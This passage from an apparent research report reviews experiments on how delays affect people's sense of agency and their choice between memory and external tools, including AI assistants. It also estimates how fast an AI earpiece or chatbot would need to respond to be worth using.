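| It ends agency | Pressing a button to make a square jump | About 566 ms | Osumi and colleagues |

The rows come from different tasks, so they don't show the order in which problems would appear on any one device. Whether people notice a delay depends heavily on what they can see or feel. Someone dragging an icon would easily notice a delay of 50 ms, but someone watching their finger on video probably wouldn't.

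Still, several results about the body involve delays of about 200 to 300 ms. *Neural Basis of the Time Window for Subjective Motor-Auditory Integration* proposes that the brain treats sensations as results of the body's own movements if they occur within a window of this length. Evidence from tickling fits this idea. People find it hard to tickle themselves, but their own touch feels more ticklish when a device delays it, and the effect grows as the delay rises to 300 ms.

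A common explanation is the comparator model. When someone moves, the brain predicts what the movement will feel and look like, then compares the prediction with what the person senses. If they match, the person feels that they caused the sensation, but a late sensation matches poorly. Even then, the person can work out afterwards that they were probably the cause, which may be why the feeling of agency persists at longer delays than the feeling of ownership in these experiments.

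### Getting used to a delay

People can adapt to a delay if it stays the same. In *Recalibration of perceived agency transfers across modalities* (Arikan, Yarrow and Fiehler, 2025), 48 students pressed a button to make a striped patch appear, either at once or 150 ms later. After 80 presses, they judged patches that appeared at various times before or after a press. Practice with the lag shifted the students' judgements of whether they had caused the patch and whether it appeared at the same time as the press.

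The shift in agency carried over to tones, although the students had practised only with patches. Arikan and colleagues took this as evidence that agency does not depend only on precisely predicting what one is about to see or hear. After people adapt to a lag, removing it can also make the result of an action seem to come before the action.

Longer exposure may also restore the feeling of ownership. Van Dam and Stephens's *Effects of prolonged exposure to feedback delay on the qualitative subjective experience* examined this in virtual reality. *Task-Irrelevant delay fails to disrupt subjective feelings of Ownership, Agency, and Presence*, by Altun, van Dam and colleagues, reports that users' feelings of ownership, agency and presence in the virtual scene improved as they adapted to the delay. A first session with a slow device may therefore be a poor guide to how it will feel after a month.

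A variable delay should be harder to get used to than a constant one. If a device is always 150 ms late, its user can make the same allowance every time, but no single allowance works if the delay is 50 ms one time and 400 ms the next. The prosthetics review mentioned above reports that unpredictable delays, like long ones, reduce the sense of agency.

The evidence on ownership is less clear. Shibuya and colleagues also tried sessions that mixed delays of 80, 280, 480 and 680 ms, either in a repeating order or at random. People felt no ownership in either case. But half the strokes came 480 or 680 ms late, and those delays had abolished the illusion even when they were constant. The average delay was 380 ms, and no session used a constant 380 ms delay for comparison. Variable delay may well be worse for ownership, but the results don't separate the effect of the variation from that of the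 long delays.

### Moving one's own hand through an implant

*Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces* (Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct test of agency in someone with an implanted BCI, a man paralysed by a neck injury. He had 96 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls the hand. A computer worked out from their signals which of four hand movements he was attempting, and the system then electrically stimulated his forearm muscles to produce that movement. He had already used the system for two years.

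In half the trials, the researchers reversed the result, so that when he tried to open his hand, for instance, it closed. After each of 844 trials, he said whether he had felt in control. When he saw the movement on a virtual arm, he said yes in 93.8% of the matching trials and 5.2% of the reversed ones. When he could feel his real hand move but not see it, the figures were 97.5% and 8.8%.

The researchers then made what he saw conflict with what he felt. He felt in control 68.9% of the time when his hand moved as he intended but the virtual arm did the opposite, and 52.2% of the time when only the virtual arm moved as he intended. The computer also identified his intentions more accurately when the movement he felt was the one he intended. Good feedback might therefore improve how well an implant works as well as how it feels to use.

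These trials show that a person can feel in control of a movement when a computer relays the command to his muscles, and that this feeling depends heavily on getting the right movement. The trials changed the movement but not its timing, so they don't show how much delay the participant would have tolerated. He was also the only participant, was exceptionally practised and had some sensation left in his arm, so other users might respond differently.

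A second experiment addressed timing more directly. In *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025) asked a user with a brain implant to watch a dot moving round a clock face. He closed his hand whenever he liked, and a tone followed 300 ms later. He then reported where the dot had been when he intended the movement, when his hand moved or when he heard the tone. According to *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, he had also taken part in the first experiment, so the two experiments are not independent evidence about BCI users in general.

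On average, he placed the intention 71 ms before the movement. In some trials the researchers switched off the muscle stimulation, so he intended to close his hand but it didn't move. In those trials he placed the intention about 200 ms earlier. When the hand does move, the intention and the movement seem to feel closer together in time. Noel and colleagues did not vary the delay between intention and movement, although their equipment seems well suited to doing so. Making the hand close 100, 300 or 600 ms late and asking the man whether he still felt in control would give the missing threshold.

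Studies of non-implanted brain-computer interfaces suggest that the delay could be quite long before a device stops feeling like one's own. Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, found that people felt less in control when what they saw differed from what the computer had read from their brains, but that their sense of agency could stay high if the difference corrected a poorly controlled action. *Mine Works Better* discusses experiments that used false feedback to make people think they were succeeding. These people felt agency even though the apparent successes could come up to three seconds away from their real attempts.

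People may tolerate this because an imagined movement, unlike a key press, has no clear moment of completion. If so, they feel in control of something they don't control, which is a reason not to use the feeling as a measure of how well a device works. Delay will be a more pressing question for implants that produce speech, because hearing their own voices late disrupted Fairbanks's readers.

### Do thoughts have a time limit too?

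All these experiments involve movements, attempted movements or touches. Researchers often define the sense of agency broadly enough to include the feeling of producing one's own thoughts, but they test it with button presses and hand movements. *Synchronous motor imagery and visual feedback of finger movement* comes a little closer to thought. It reports that some people feel ownership of a rubber hand when it moves in time with a finger movement they only imagine. But they are still imagining a movement, and they can see whether the hand performs it.

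The same limits may well not apply to thoughts, because the comparator model requires a prediction to compare with the result. Ruth's brain can predict what she will see when she moves her finger, but it can't predict her old colleague's name when she tries to remember it, because then she wouldn't need to search for it.

Ruth's own memory is also slow and irregular. The name might come to her in half a second or ten minutes later, and either way it would feel like remembering. So a delay of more than 300 ms can't be enough to make a thought feel foreign. An implant might even feel more natural if it delivered the name after two seconds than if it did so instantly, because an instant answer could arrive before she had begun to look for it.

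*Apparent mental causation* (1999), by the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, describes the best-known experiment on thought and timing. A participant and someone secretly working with the experimenters both had their hands on a board attached to a computer mouse. Together they moved the cursor over a picture of many small objects, and from time to time they had to stop. The participant also heard words through headphones, some of which named objects in the picture.

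On some trials, the experimenters' accomplice forced the cursor to stop at a particular object, such as a swan. The participant heard the word "swan" 30 seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it. Participants then rated how much they had intended the stop. They gave higher ratings when the word came one or five seconds before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or one second after.

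Wegner and Wheatley concluded that people infer that they willed an event when a fitting thought comes shortly before it and they see no other obvious cause. If they are right, the delay can be much longer than for a rubber hand, since a thought five seconds before the event was still recent enough. The order also matters, so a device that acted a second before its user thought of the action might not seem to carry out the user's will.

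The experiment has drawn criticism, partly because Wegner later argued that the experience of conscious will is an illusion. The philosopher Alfred Mele replied in *Effective Intentions* (2009) that people's mistakes in unusual situations do not show that their conscious intentions never cause their actions. The participants also had a hand on the board, so they could reasonably think they might have helped to stop it. Later researchers have tended to combine the two explanations. Arikan and colleagues attribute to Moore and Haggard the view that people rely on predictions about their movements when these are reliable, and otherwise infer their agency afterwards.

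A more basic limitation for AI components is that these experiments provide very little evidence about whether a supplied thought feels like one's own. Wegner and Wheatley planted a thought and asked participants whether they felt responsible for an event, not whether the thought itself felt like their own. Participants also knew they were hearing the words through headphones. None of these experiments varied the delay before a device supplied an idea and then asked people whether the idea felt like theirs.

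A virtual-reality prototype described in *Is it Me?* (Zhang, Villa and El Ali, 2026) could help to test this. It listens to its user, rewrites or extends what they say with a language model, and speaks the result through their avatar in a copy of their voice. This takes about 11.6 seconds, most of it spent generating the speech. Zhang and colleagues expect long delays to make the avatar feel like a separate machine, but they had not yet tested this with users. They also cite earlier findings that people sometimes remember an AI system's contributions as their own. A user might therefore recognise a sentence as the machine's when they hear it, but remember it a week later as their own idea.

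## How does delay change whether people use a tool or their memory?

A delay can change how much people use a device even when they don't notice the delay. Someone following a recipe can check the page before every step, or read several steps and cook from memory. Checking is easy if the book is open on the counter, but if the recipe is on a phone that keeps locking, the cook is more inclined to rely on memory, even at the risk of a mistake. People make the same trade-off when they choose between asking an AI assistant and trying to remember.

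### Saving time or sparing memory

Gray, Sims and colleagues (2006) argue in *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis* that people mix looking, moving and remembering in whatever way takes the least time, without deciding to. The hypothesis covers behaviour lasting from about a third of a second to three seconds, such as glancing at a page or recalling a word.

A hard constraint leaves no choice. For instance, a cash machine pays out only after the customer puts in a card. A soft constraint makes some ways of doing a task more likely. Time is a soft constraint because training or a deliberate decision can override it. For example, a cook in no hurry can choose to learn the whole recipe before starting to cook.

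Under the rival minimum memory hypothesis, people would rather look again than remember, even when looking takes much longer. The hypothesis comes from Dana Ballard and colleagues' work on block-copying, the task in Kaplan's argument about eye movements. For most of the eight blocks in a pattern, participants looked at the pattern twice, once for the colour and once for the position. This took about 3 seconds, compared with about 1.5 seconds to take in both at one glance. Ballard and colleagues inferred that people will take longer over a task so that they have less to remember.

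Gray and colleagues found a flaw in this comparison. Participants used the single glance only near the end of a pattern, when they had already looked at it many times and had probably learned some of it. The 1.5 seconds therefore leaves out the time they had spent memorising earlier. If that time were added, remembering might be no faster than looking twice.

### Wrong from memory, with the answer a click away

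Gray and Fu (2004), in *Soft constraints in interactive behavior*, had 72 students program a simulated video recorder to record four television shows. A window below the recorder held each show's start time, end time, day and channel. Students had to program a show correctly twice in a row before they could go on to the next.

Three groups of 24 students took part. The free-access group could see the details all the time. For the grey-box group, a grey box covered each detail until the student moved the mouse to it and clicked. The memory-test group had the same boxes, but had to learn the details and pass a test on them before every attempt. Gray and Fu used existing models of human performance to estimate how long each group would need to look up a detail or remember it.

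| Group | Looking up a detail | Remembering it |
|---|---|---|
| Free access | About 500 ms | 500–1,000 ms (weak memory) |
| Grey box | 1,000–1,500 ms | 500–1,000 ms (weak memory) |
| Memory test | 1,000–1,500 ms | 100–300 ms (strong memory) |

If people try to save time, the grey-box group should rely on weak memories, because recalling one is usually faster than clicking. The students did roughly this, opening a box 293 times over 223 correct attempts, or about 1.3 times per attempt. They sometimes checked a detail just before entering it but hardly ever while entering it or just afterwards, when a check would have caught a mistake. In a second experiment, eight students had free access to the details, and an eye tracker showed that they looked at them about 4.3 times as often.

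The memory-test group needed the fewest attempts to get the shows right. The grey-box group needed the most, although the difference between it and the free-access group was not statistically reliable. Students in both of these groups could have avoided their mistakes by comparing the settings with the window before they finished. Skipping that check saved them fractions of a second, but their mistakes led to extra attempts that kept them in the experiment longer.

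This result shows that perfect information can go unused because it takes half a second longer to reach than a poor memory. Gray and Fu argue that people try to save time over the next second or so, which can work against their larger goal. The result doesn't show that memorising was faster overall, because the count of attempts leaves out the time the memory-test group spent studying.

### How much delay does it take?

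To test the two hypotheses more directly, Gray and colleagues returned to block-copying, but covered the pattern. In their first experiment, one group uncovered it by moving the mouse into its window, while another group also had to wait one second. The wait cut the average number of looks per pattern from 6.4 to 4.1. People who had to wait also looked for longer the first time, and then placed 2.9 blocks correctly from memory, compared with 1.9 for those who didn't.

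In a second experiment there was no enforced wait, but people had to click a button to see the pattern. For some of them the button was only eight pixels wide, so aiming at it took time. People with the largest button looked 5.1 times per pattern, compared with 3.5 times for people with the smallest. Enforced waits had a similar effect, which suggests that the time mattered, whether people spent it aiming or waiting.

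A third experiment used six delays, with different students at each.

| Delay before the pattern appeared (ms) | 0 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks per pattern | 5.6 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Length of first look (ms) | 1,603 | 1,702 | 1,929 | 2,392 | 3,614 | 4,634 |
| Blocks placed correctly after first look | 2.00 | 2.39 | 2.49 | 2.94 | 3.11 | 3.58 |

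People relied a little more on memory with each increase in delay, with no sharp threshold, and even at 3.2 seconds they still looked about three times per pattern. The shift was steepest at the start. The first 200 ms of delay removed 0.8 looks per pattern, while going from 1.6 to 3.2 seconds removed only 0.6. These figures give designers no evidence of a safe delay below which people will use a device as if it were instant.

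The change in strategy also cut people's waiting time by about half. At the longest delay, they looked 2.9 times and waited about nine seconds per pattern. If they had kept looking 5.6 times, they would have waited about 18 seconds.

A shift towards memory doesn't by itself refute the minimum memory hypothesis, since people who dislike remembering might still do more of it when looking takes long enough. Gray and colleagues therefore wrote a program that did the same task and was designed only to finish as soon as possible. It had human limits, including realistic times for moving the eyes and the mouse, and it could forget what it had memorised. Over 100,000 practice trials at each delay, it learned how many blocks to memorise at a time. The best number for the first look was two with no delay, five at 1.6 seconds, and all eight at 3.2 seconds, even though the program would forget some of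 them.

The program's choices included some random variation, as people's do, and its results closely matched theirs. Across the six delays, it accounted for about 97% of the variation in blocks placed and number of looks. This is good evidence that saving time can explain the shift, especially because the time differences were small. With no delay, the best and worst first choices differed by only about 1.5 seconds in a 26-second task. But Gray and colleagues had adjusted four of the program's settings to fit the number of blocks that people placed. They also had no rival program to compare it with, because nobody had stated the minimum memory hypothesis precisely enough to write one. People might still mildly prefer to spare their memory.

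Gray and colleagues conclude that people don't care whether information comes from memory or from the world, only how much time and effort it takes to get. This fits Clark and Chalmers's comparison of Otto's notebook with Inga's memory, but their critics could still say the notebook is only a tool.

### What later copying experiments add

*Shifting reliance between the internal and external world*, a meta-analysis of copying experiments, confirms that people generally rely more on memory as outside information becomes harder to reach. *Differential aspects of attention predict the depth of visual working memory encoding* describes two experiments with delays of 200, 1,500 and 3,000 ms. Longer delays generally led people to look less often and memorise more.

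However, people memorise only a little more when looking becomes harder. In *When Natural Behavior Engages Working Memory*, participants had to move their bodies to find what they needed. As the required movement grew, the average number of features they held in memory rose only from about one to about two. *Relying on the external world* (Böing, de Zwart and colleagues, 2024) found that its 88 participants used different strategies but rarely memorised much at once, even when looking was harder. They may have been saving time rather than sparing their memory, because memorising takes time too. Gray's program also took in only two blocks at first when there was no delay.

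Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Memory Use*, tested whether people with better memories depend less on looking. They measured the memory capacity of 60 people and then gave them a copying task. People relied more on memory when the pattern was further from the workspace, placing 1.58 items per look instead of 1.41. Memory capacity had no detectable relationship to how much people used their memories.

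An unpredictable delay seems to make people rely on memory about as much as a steady one does. In *Just-in-Time Encoding Into Visual Working Memory Is Contingent Upon Constant Availability* (Hoogerbrugge, Strauch and colleagues, 2024), 15 people copied patterns of six shapes. They typically placed 1.35 shapes per look when the pattern appeared immediately and about 2.4 when it appeared after two seconds. The result was similar when the delay varied around an average of two seconds. As people relied more on memory, their errors rose from about 0.3 per pattern to between 0.7 and 1.

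In an earlier experiment, Hoogerbrugge and colleagues hid the pattern at intervals. Hiding it for a third of the time reduced the typical number of looks from 7.7 to 6.9, but hiding it for two thirds of the time reduced it only to 6.6. They concluded that having any break in access matters more than the break's length or predictability. This fits the steep start in Gray's results. It also gives some practical meaning to Clark and Chalmers's requirement that Otto's notebook be constantly available, since people begin to treat a source differently as soon as they can't count on having it immediately.

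### When would an AI source win?

These experiments suggest a way to estimate how fast an AI source would have to be. Suppose Ruth thinks her old colleague is called Martin but isn't sure. She can trust her memory, or she can ask her earpiece. Let *m* be the time she needs to recall a name, *e* the chance that her memory is wrong, *a* the total time to get a name from the earpiece, *q* the chance that the earpiece is wrong, and *R* the time it takes to recover from a mistake. On average, the earpiece saves her time if

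*a* + *qR* < *m* + *eR*,

which means that its total time must be less than *m* + (*e* − *q*)*R*.

The table shows this calculation for four cases. The recall times lie within Gray and Fu's estimates, but the other numbers are only illustrative. In every case the earpiece is wrong 5% of the time.

| Ruth's memory | Recall time | Chance she is wrong | Recovery time | Earpiece must take less than |
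|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.75 s | 20% | 1 s | 0.9 s |
| Weak | 0.75 s | 20% | 10 s | 2.25 s |
| Weak | 0.75 s | 20% | 5 minutes | About 46 s |
| Strong | 0.2 s | 2% | 10 s | No delay is short enough |

If Ruth would spend ten seconds apologizing for a wrong name, the earpiece helps only if asking the question, waiting and hearing the answer take no more than 2.25 seconds in total. If asking and hearing take 1.5 seconds, the system has only 0.75 seconds to respond. If the mistake would take up five minutes, waiting much longer would still be worthwhile. When she knows the name well, even an instant answer would not help, because the earpiece makes more mistakes than she does.

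The speed at which an AI source becomes a better choice than memory therefore depends on how good the person's memory is, how reliable the source is and how serious a mistake would be. The formula also assumes that people notice mistakes, which they may not do if they accept an AI system's answers uncritically.

It shows which choice would be faster, but people may not make that choice. Gray and Fu's students relied on weak memories although a mistake could force them to make another attempt, so they seem to have given too little weight to the time they might lose later. If Ruth did the same and compared only the immediate times, she would ask the earpiece only if the whole exchange took less than 0.75 seconds, and asking alone might take longer than that. People could therefore leave an accurate assistant unused in many situations where it would have saved them time overall.

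This affects whether a device could be part of someone's cognition, because Clark's conditions require that the person typically use it. A slow device may not meet this requirement, even if the person never decided to stop using it.

### Half a second in open-ended work

Much of what people do with computers has no fixed goal, unlike copying blocks. In *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis*, Liu and Heer (2014) asked 16 people with data analysis experience to think aloud while exploring two large datasets through linked charts. One recorded where people had checked in on a social network, and the other recorded delays to American flights. With one of the two datasets, the software added 500 ms to each of the main operations.

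With the delay, people moved the mouse less and examined less of the data. They also made fewer observations per minute, drew fewer generalisations and proposed fewer hypotheses. Their sessions were no shorter and they asked questions about as often, so they did not seem to have lost interest.

The delay harmed brushing most. In brushing, moving the mouse over part of one chart highlights the matching data in the others. This normally took 20 ms, so the display changed almost continuously. Zooming already took a second, and the extra half-second had no reliable effect on how often people tried it. Liu and Heer suggest that people tolerate more delay in operations they expect to be slow. The difference may also be partly due to the software dropping some inputs during the delay to stop a queue from building up, which meant that people saw fewer updates as well as later ones.

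Few participants realised that the delay had changed how they worked. Six of the 16 reported no difference in responsiveness between the two sessions, and 15 thought the delay had not influenced them. This is what we would expect if people adjust to small delays without deciding to. Asking users whether a system is fast enough may therefore not reveal whether its speed is changing their behaviour.

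The effect could outlast the delay. People who started with the slow version made observations and generalisations at a lower rate in their second session, which had no delay. Liu and Heer also mention that when Google searches took about 300 ms longer, people searched less, and continued to search less for days after the normal speed returned. The break-even formula leaves out such habits. Someone who learned to avoid a slow assistant might keep avoiding it after it became faster.

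A half-second delay does not always affect what people choose, however. Battle, Crouser and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Latency and Task Complexity in Predicting Visual Search Behavior*, asked people online to find a picture of a dinosaur in a large grid of bird pictures. They could see only a small part of the grid at a time. People weren't told that there were two dinosaurs, or that the pictures on the way to one of them loaded more slowly. In pilot tests, a delay of 500 ms had no effect on which dinosaur people found first. When people had no idea where to look, even delays of up to 14 seconds had no reliable effect.

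Delay mattered when the task was easier. When people knew that the dinosaur was directly to the left or right, 19 out of 20 found the faster dinosaur first at the longest delay, compared with 10 out of 21 with no delay. Battle and colleagues then repeated this version with delays spread evenly between zero and 14 seconds. The chance of finding the faster dinosaur first rose gradually with delay, from about 50% to about 85%, but the trend was weak and not statistically significant. As with the blocks, they found no sudden change in behaviour.

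The two results are compatible, because Battle and colleagues measured which way people went and Liu and Heer measured how much people discovered. Someone who is lost may put up with a slow source because they have nothing better, while someone with a good alternative, such as a faster route or a fairly reliable memory, has more reason to avoid it.

### Confidence as well as time

People can't observe the chance that their memory is wrong, so they go by how confident they feel. Two people with equally good memories may therefore treat the same device differently. If Ruth believes her chance of being wrong is 40% when it is really 20%, the ten-second mistake would seem to justify waiting up to 4.25 seconds for the earpiece, when it really justifies only 2.25.

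The evidence on confidence comes mainly from experiments on reminders. Chiu and Gilbert (2023), in *Influence of the physical effort of reminder-setting on strategic offloading*, found that people set fewer reminders when setting one took more physical effort, however much they had to remember. They also found evidence that people with less confidence in their memories set more reminders. *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading* reports the same link with confidence when people offload of their own accord.

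*Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* reviews experiments in which people could work out the best number of reminders to use but typically used too many. They also tended to underestimate their own memories, which would explain some of the excess. But in one experiment, easy practice and positive feedback made a group overconfident, and they still used too many reminders, though the excess was smaller. So confidence is not the only reason, and people may also prefer to avoid mental effort.

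That would be closer to the minimum memory hypothesis than to the soft constraints hypothesis. It would also be the opposite of what Gray and Fu's students did, since they trusted their memories too much. The difference may lie in the timescale. Looking at a channel number is a choice people make in under a second, mostly without thinking, while setting a reminder is a deliberate choice about something they might forget later. The soft constraints hypothesis covers only the first kind of choice. People could therefore use an AI system too little for quick questions and too much for managing their appointments.

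### What people remember afterwards

Whether people look something up also affects what they know later. *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments* describes a copying task by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people had to open a window to see the pattern, and cites it as evidence that people consider how much time or effort access takes. Grinschgl and colleagues also gave people an unexpected memory test after such a task. When access was slower, people looked less and copied less efficiently, but they remembered the patterns better. People who had to rely on the window could make up for almost all of the harm to their memory if they knew a test was coming.

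Offloading can also free memory for other things. The same paper describes an experiment by Storm and Stone in which people who could save a list of words on a computer learned the next list more easily, because the old words interfered less. Offloading may therefore be worthwhile for someone who will always have the computer.

Making an AI source faster may therefore weaken people's own memory of the information it provides. If they consulted it more and remembered less as a result, they would have reason to consult it again the next time they needed the same information, even if it had become no faster.

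## How fast are AI assistants, and what does their delay do to users?

In the copying experiments, people began to rely more on memory when they had to wait only a fifth of a second to see the pattern. Most AI assistants take longer than that to start an answer, and the most capable ones can take minutes. The user also spends time wording the question, reading the answer and perhaps checking it.

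### Where the delay comes from

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. When someone sends a question, it travels over the network to the company's servers, where it may have to queue. The model then processes the whole prompt, which includes the question, the earlier conversation and any documents, in a stage called prefill. After prefill, the model can produce its first token and send it back. Time to first token is the delay between sending the prompt and receiving that token.

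The model can process many prompt tokens at once, so prefill adds little delay when the question is short. The delay is much longer for an assistant that must process a long record of someone's life. Epoch AI, a research institute, measured time to first token for prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol took about 1.3 seconds at 50,000 tokens and 17.4 seconds at 850,000.

Adding the same amount of text delayed OpenAI's models more when the prompt was already long. A standard language model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the text means about four times as many comparisons. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, each extra 10,000 tokens added about 0.13 seconds regardless of the prompt's length. Epoch AI infers that Anthropic designed its models to avoid much of this extra work.

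An assistant that kept years of Ruth's conversations in its prompt might therefore take more than ten seconds to start telling her a name. Developers can avoid most of this wait by storing the conversations separately and fetching only the relevant ones. They can also cache text that doesn't change, which means storing the results of the model's processing for reuse. Epoch AI cached only about the first 2,000 tokens, so its figures apply when nearly all the text is new.

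After the first token, the model produces the rest one at a time. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 45 to 49 tokens per second. Someone reading 240 words a minute reads about five tokens per second, so the text appears about nine times as fast as they can read it. Generating tokens faster would therefore do little for the reader once an answer has started.

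Faster generation would help a great deal before the answer starts. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps first, and the user usually sees only a summary of them or nothing. At 50 tokens per second, 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning take 40 seconds. Willison (2026) quotes a member of OpenAI's staff as saying that its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark ran at over 1,200 tokens per second, which would cut the wait to less than two seconds. Willison also reports that the hardware company Taalas ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, at 17,000 tokens per second. Neither is among the most capable models, but their speeds show that a model can reason at length without making the user wait long.

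### What does more capability cost in time?

Some models produce hidden reasoning before they answer, so Artificial Analysis reports the time to the first token of the answer itself. In late November 2026, its *LLM Leaderboard* listed 0.69 seconds for Celeris-1, a fast text model; 1.95 seconds for GPT-5.5 Instant, an OpenAI chat model; and 0.19 seconds for Tiny Aya Global, a very small model.

Users can set how much reasoning some models do. The figures in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* show how much longer tasks take when the model reasons more. The score combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and the time per task is how long the model spends generating text for each one.

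| Effort setting | Wait for the answer to start | Time per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.1 s | 3.1 min | 43 |
| Medium | 5.9 s | 6.6 min | 52 |
| High | 36.7 s | 8.0 min | 55 |
| Extra high | 96.5 s | 9.4 min | 55 |
| Maximum | 200.4 s | 19.2 min | 57 |

The first few seconds of extra reasoning help the most. Raising the effort setting from low to medium adds nine points to the score and less than three seconds to the wait, while raising it from medium to maximum adds only five points and more than three minutes. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's model scored 49 at the maximum setting, one point less than at the setting below it.

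Slower models don't always score higher. The highest-scoring entry on the leaderboard took 41.5 minutes per task and scored 65, while Upstage's Solar Pro 4 took 63.5 minutes and scored 14. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* reports that GPT-6 Luna took 0.6 minutes per task at low effort.

The trade-off between speed and quality also changes as models improve. OpenAI tested its models on OSWorld 2.0, a set of tasks in which an agent operates a computer, and estimated the time per task by simulation. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. So a user who won't wait more than a few seconds will get better answers every year, but will probably still miss the best ones available at the time.

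### Can a voice assistant keep up with a conversation?

When people talk, the gap between one person's turn and the next is usually about 200 milliseconds (ms). Preparing even one word takes longer than that, so people plan their reply while they are still listening and predict when the other person will finish.

A traditional voice assistant works in stages, which *Introducing Eleven Realtime* (Kim, 2026) lists as speech recognition, detecting when someone is speaking, deciding whose turn it is, running the language model, and turning the reply into speech. Each stage can add delay. It is hard to tell when a person has finished, because people also pause in the middle of sentences. A system that waits for 300 ms of silence before starting its reply has already exceeded the usual gap between speakers in human conversation.

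Newer systems do more of this within a single model. Blake (2026), in *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI*, reports response times of under 500 ms for Google's Gemini 3.8 Live, which users can also interrupt. Ganglani (2026), in *Low-Latency AI*, gives 232 ms for OpenAI's older GPT-4o and calls this close to human conversational speed. But 232 ms was the model's fastest response, and slow responses affect a conversation too. If an assistant sometimes takes three seconds, its user will wonder whether to repeat the question.

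*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports an experiment in which people in virtual reality talked to characters that ran on a language model and replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Each increase in delay made the characters seem slower, and delay affected how much people trusted them. Most people said they would use the fastest system, and they rejected the slowest.

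For Ruth, half a second may be fast enough. In the earlier break-even example, where a wrong name would mean spending ten seconds apologising, her earpiece had 0.75 seconds to respond. A live voice model could meet that limit if it already had the name, but a chat model that takes two seconds could not. The earpiece would also have to recognise the man's face in that time.

### When the person is slower than the machine

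Suppose someone at work needs a fact, types a 20-word question and gets a 100-word answer. The table estimates how long each step takes, assuming that the person types 40 words a minute, speaks 150 and reads 240. The spoken answer is shorter, at 30 words, because listening is slower than reading. The times for noticing and checking are only illustrative.

| Step | Typed, fast chat model | Typed, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort | Spoken, live voice model |
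|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the need | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Wording the question | 30 s | 30 s | 8 s |
| Waiting | 2 s | 200 s | 0.5 s |
| Reading or hearing the answer | 25 s | 25 s | 12 s |
| Checking it | 20 s | 20 s | 20 s |
| Total | 79 s | 277 s | 42.5 s |
| Machine's share | 3% | 72% | 1% |

With the fast chat model, an instant response would save two seconds out of 79. Speaking the question instead of typing it would save 22 seconds. Companies that have cut the wait to a second or two have little to gain from cutting it further, at least for questions like this one. An implant that sent prompts to an AI could shorten the wording step but would not shorten the reading or checking.

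The person's own steps take 77 seconds when they type. GPT-6 Astra is faster than that at high effort, taking about 37 seconds, but slower at extra high effort. People may still notice the 37 seconds more than their own 77, because they have nothing to do while they wait.

The machine's speed matters most for the short, frequent questions that people would otherwise answer from memory. Ruth can say "Who's that?" in about a second and hear the name in half a second, and she has no time to check it. A two-second wait would be the longest part of the exchange.

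Checking the assistant's answers is the hardest step to shorten. A faster model doesn't make its answers quicker to check, and a more capable one may give longer answers that take more work to check. Some people will skip checking to save time, which is safe only if the assistant rarely makes mistakes.

### Help that comes before the question

An assistant can predict what a person wants without a written request. Code editors do this with inline completion, in which a model suggests the next few words or lines while the programmer types. The programmer either accepts the suggestion or keeps typing.

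Text completion has to be fast because the user keeps typing. Someone who types 40 words a minute presses a key about every 300 ms, so a suggestion that takes half a second will be a letter or two out of date when it appears. At the speed of GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, generating a 30-token suggestion takes about 25 ms, so the network and prefill would cause most of the delay and faster generation would hardly reduce it.

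Suggestions also take time to read, even when they are wrong. Five words take about 1.25 seconds to read and 7.5 seconds to type, so someone who reads every suggestion saves time only if more than one in six is right. The proportion would have to be higher for code, which takes longer to check than prose, and higher still if a wrong suggestion interrupts the person's train of thought.

An always-on assistant can also remove the noticing step. If Ruth's earpiece spoke the man's name as soon as its camera recognised him, she wouldn't have to realise that she had forgotten it. She would also avoid the mistake made by Gray and Fu's students, who relied on weak memories rather than click to see the facts. But the earpiece would have to predict when she needed help. If it named everyone she met, she would keep hearing the names of people she already knew, and might well take it off.

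### What users make of a slow answer

Software designers have long used three rough limits for delay. A response within 0.1 seconds feels immediate, one within a second doesn't interrupt a person's thoughts, and after about ten seconds their attention wanders. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested whether delays on this scale matter with a chatbot. They gave 240 people three writing tasks and an assistant that ran on GPT-4o. Some people wrote something creative, such as a slogan, while others gave advice, for example on a job offer. The assistant began each answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. It held answers back to create these delays, so the longer waits involved no extra reasoning.

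Delay had no detectable effect on how many prompts people sent or how often they copied the answers. In the copying experiments, by contrast, a delay of 3.2 seconds roughly halved the number of looks. This may be because people could avoid more waiting in the copying task. Tan and colleagues' participants sent five or six prompts in a session of about 25 minutes, so even 20-second delays added up to only about two minutes, or 8% of the time. In the copying task, looking as often as before would have made the whole task much longer. People could also rely on memory instead of looking again, whereas someone who needs a slogan has no equally quick alternative to the chatbot.

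The experiment could also have missed a small effect, since Tan and colleagues chose a sample size meant to detect medium ones. A few participants said they adapted to the delay by putting more into each prompt.

People rated answers as more thoughtful when they began after nine seconds (6.09 on a seven-point scale) or 20 seconds (6.11) than after two (5.76). They also found the answers slightly more useful after nine seconds than after two. Their trust did not change reliably. About 31% of those who noticed a delay took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, while 14% suspected a technical problem.

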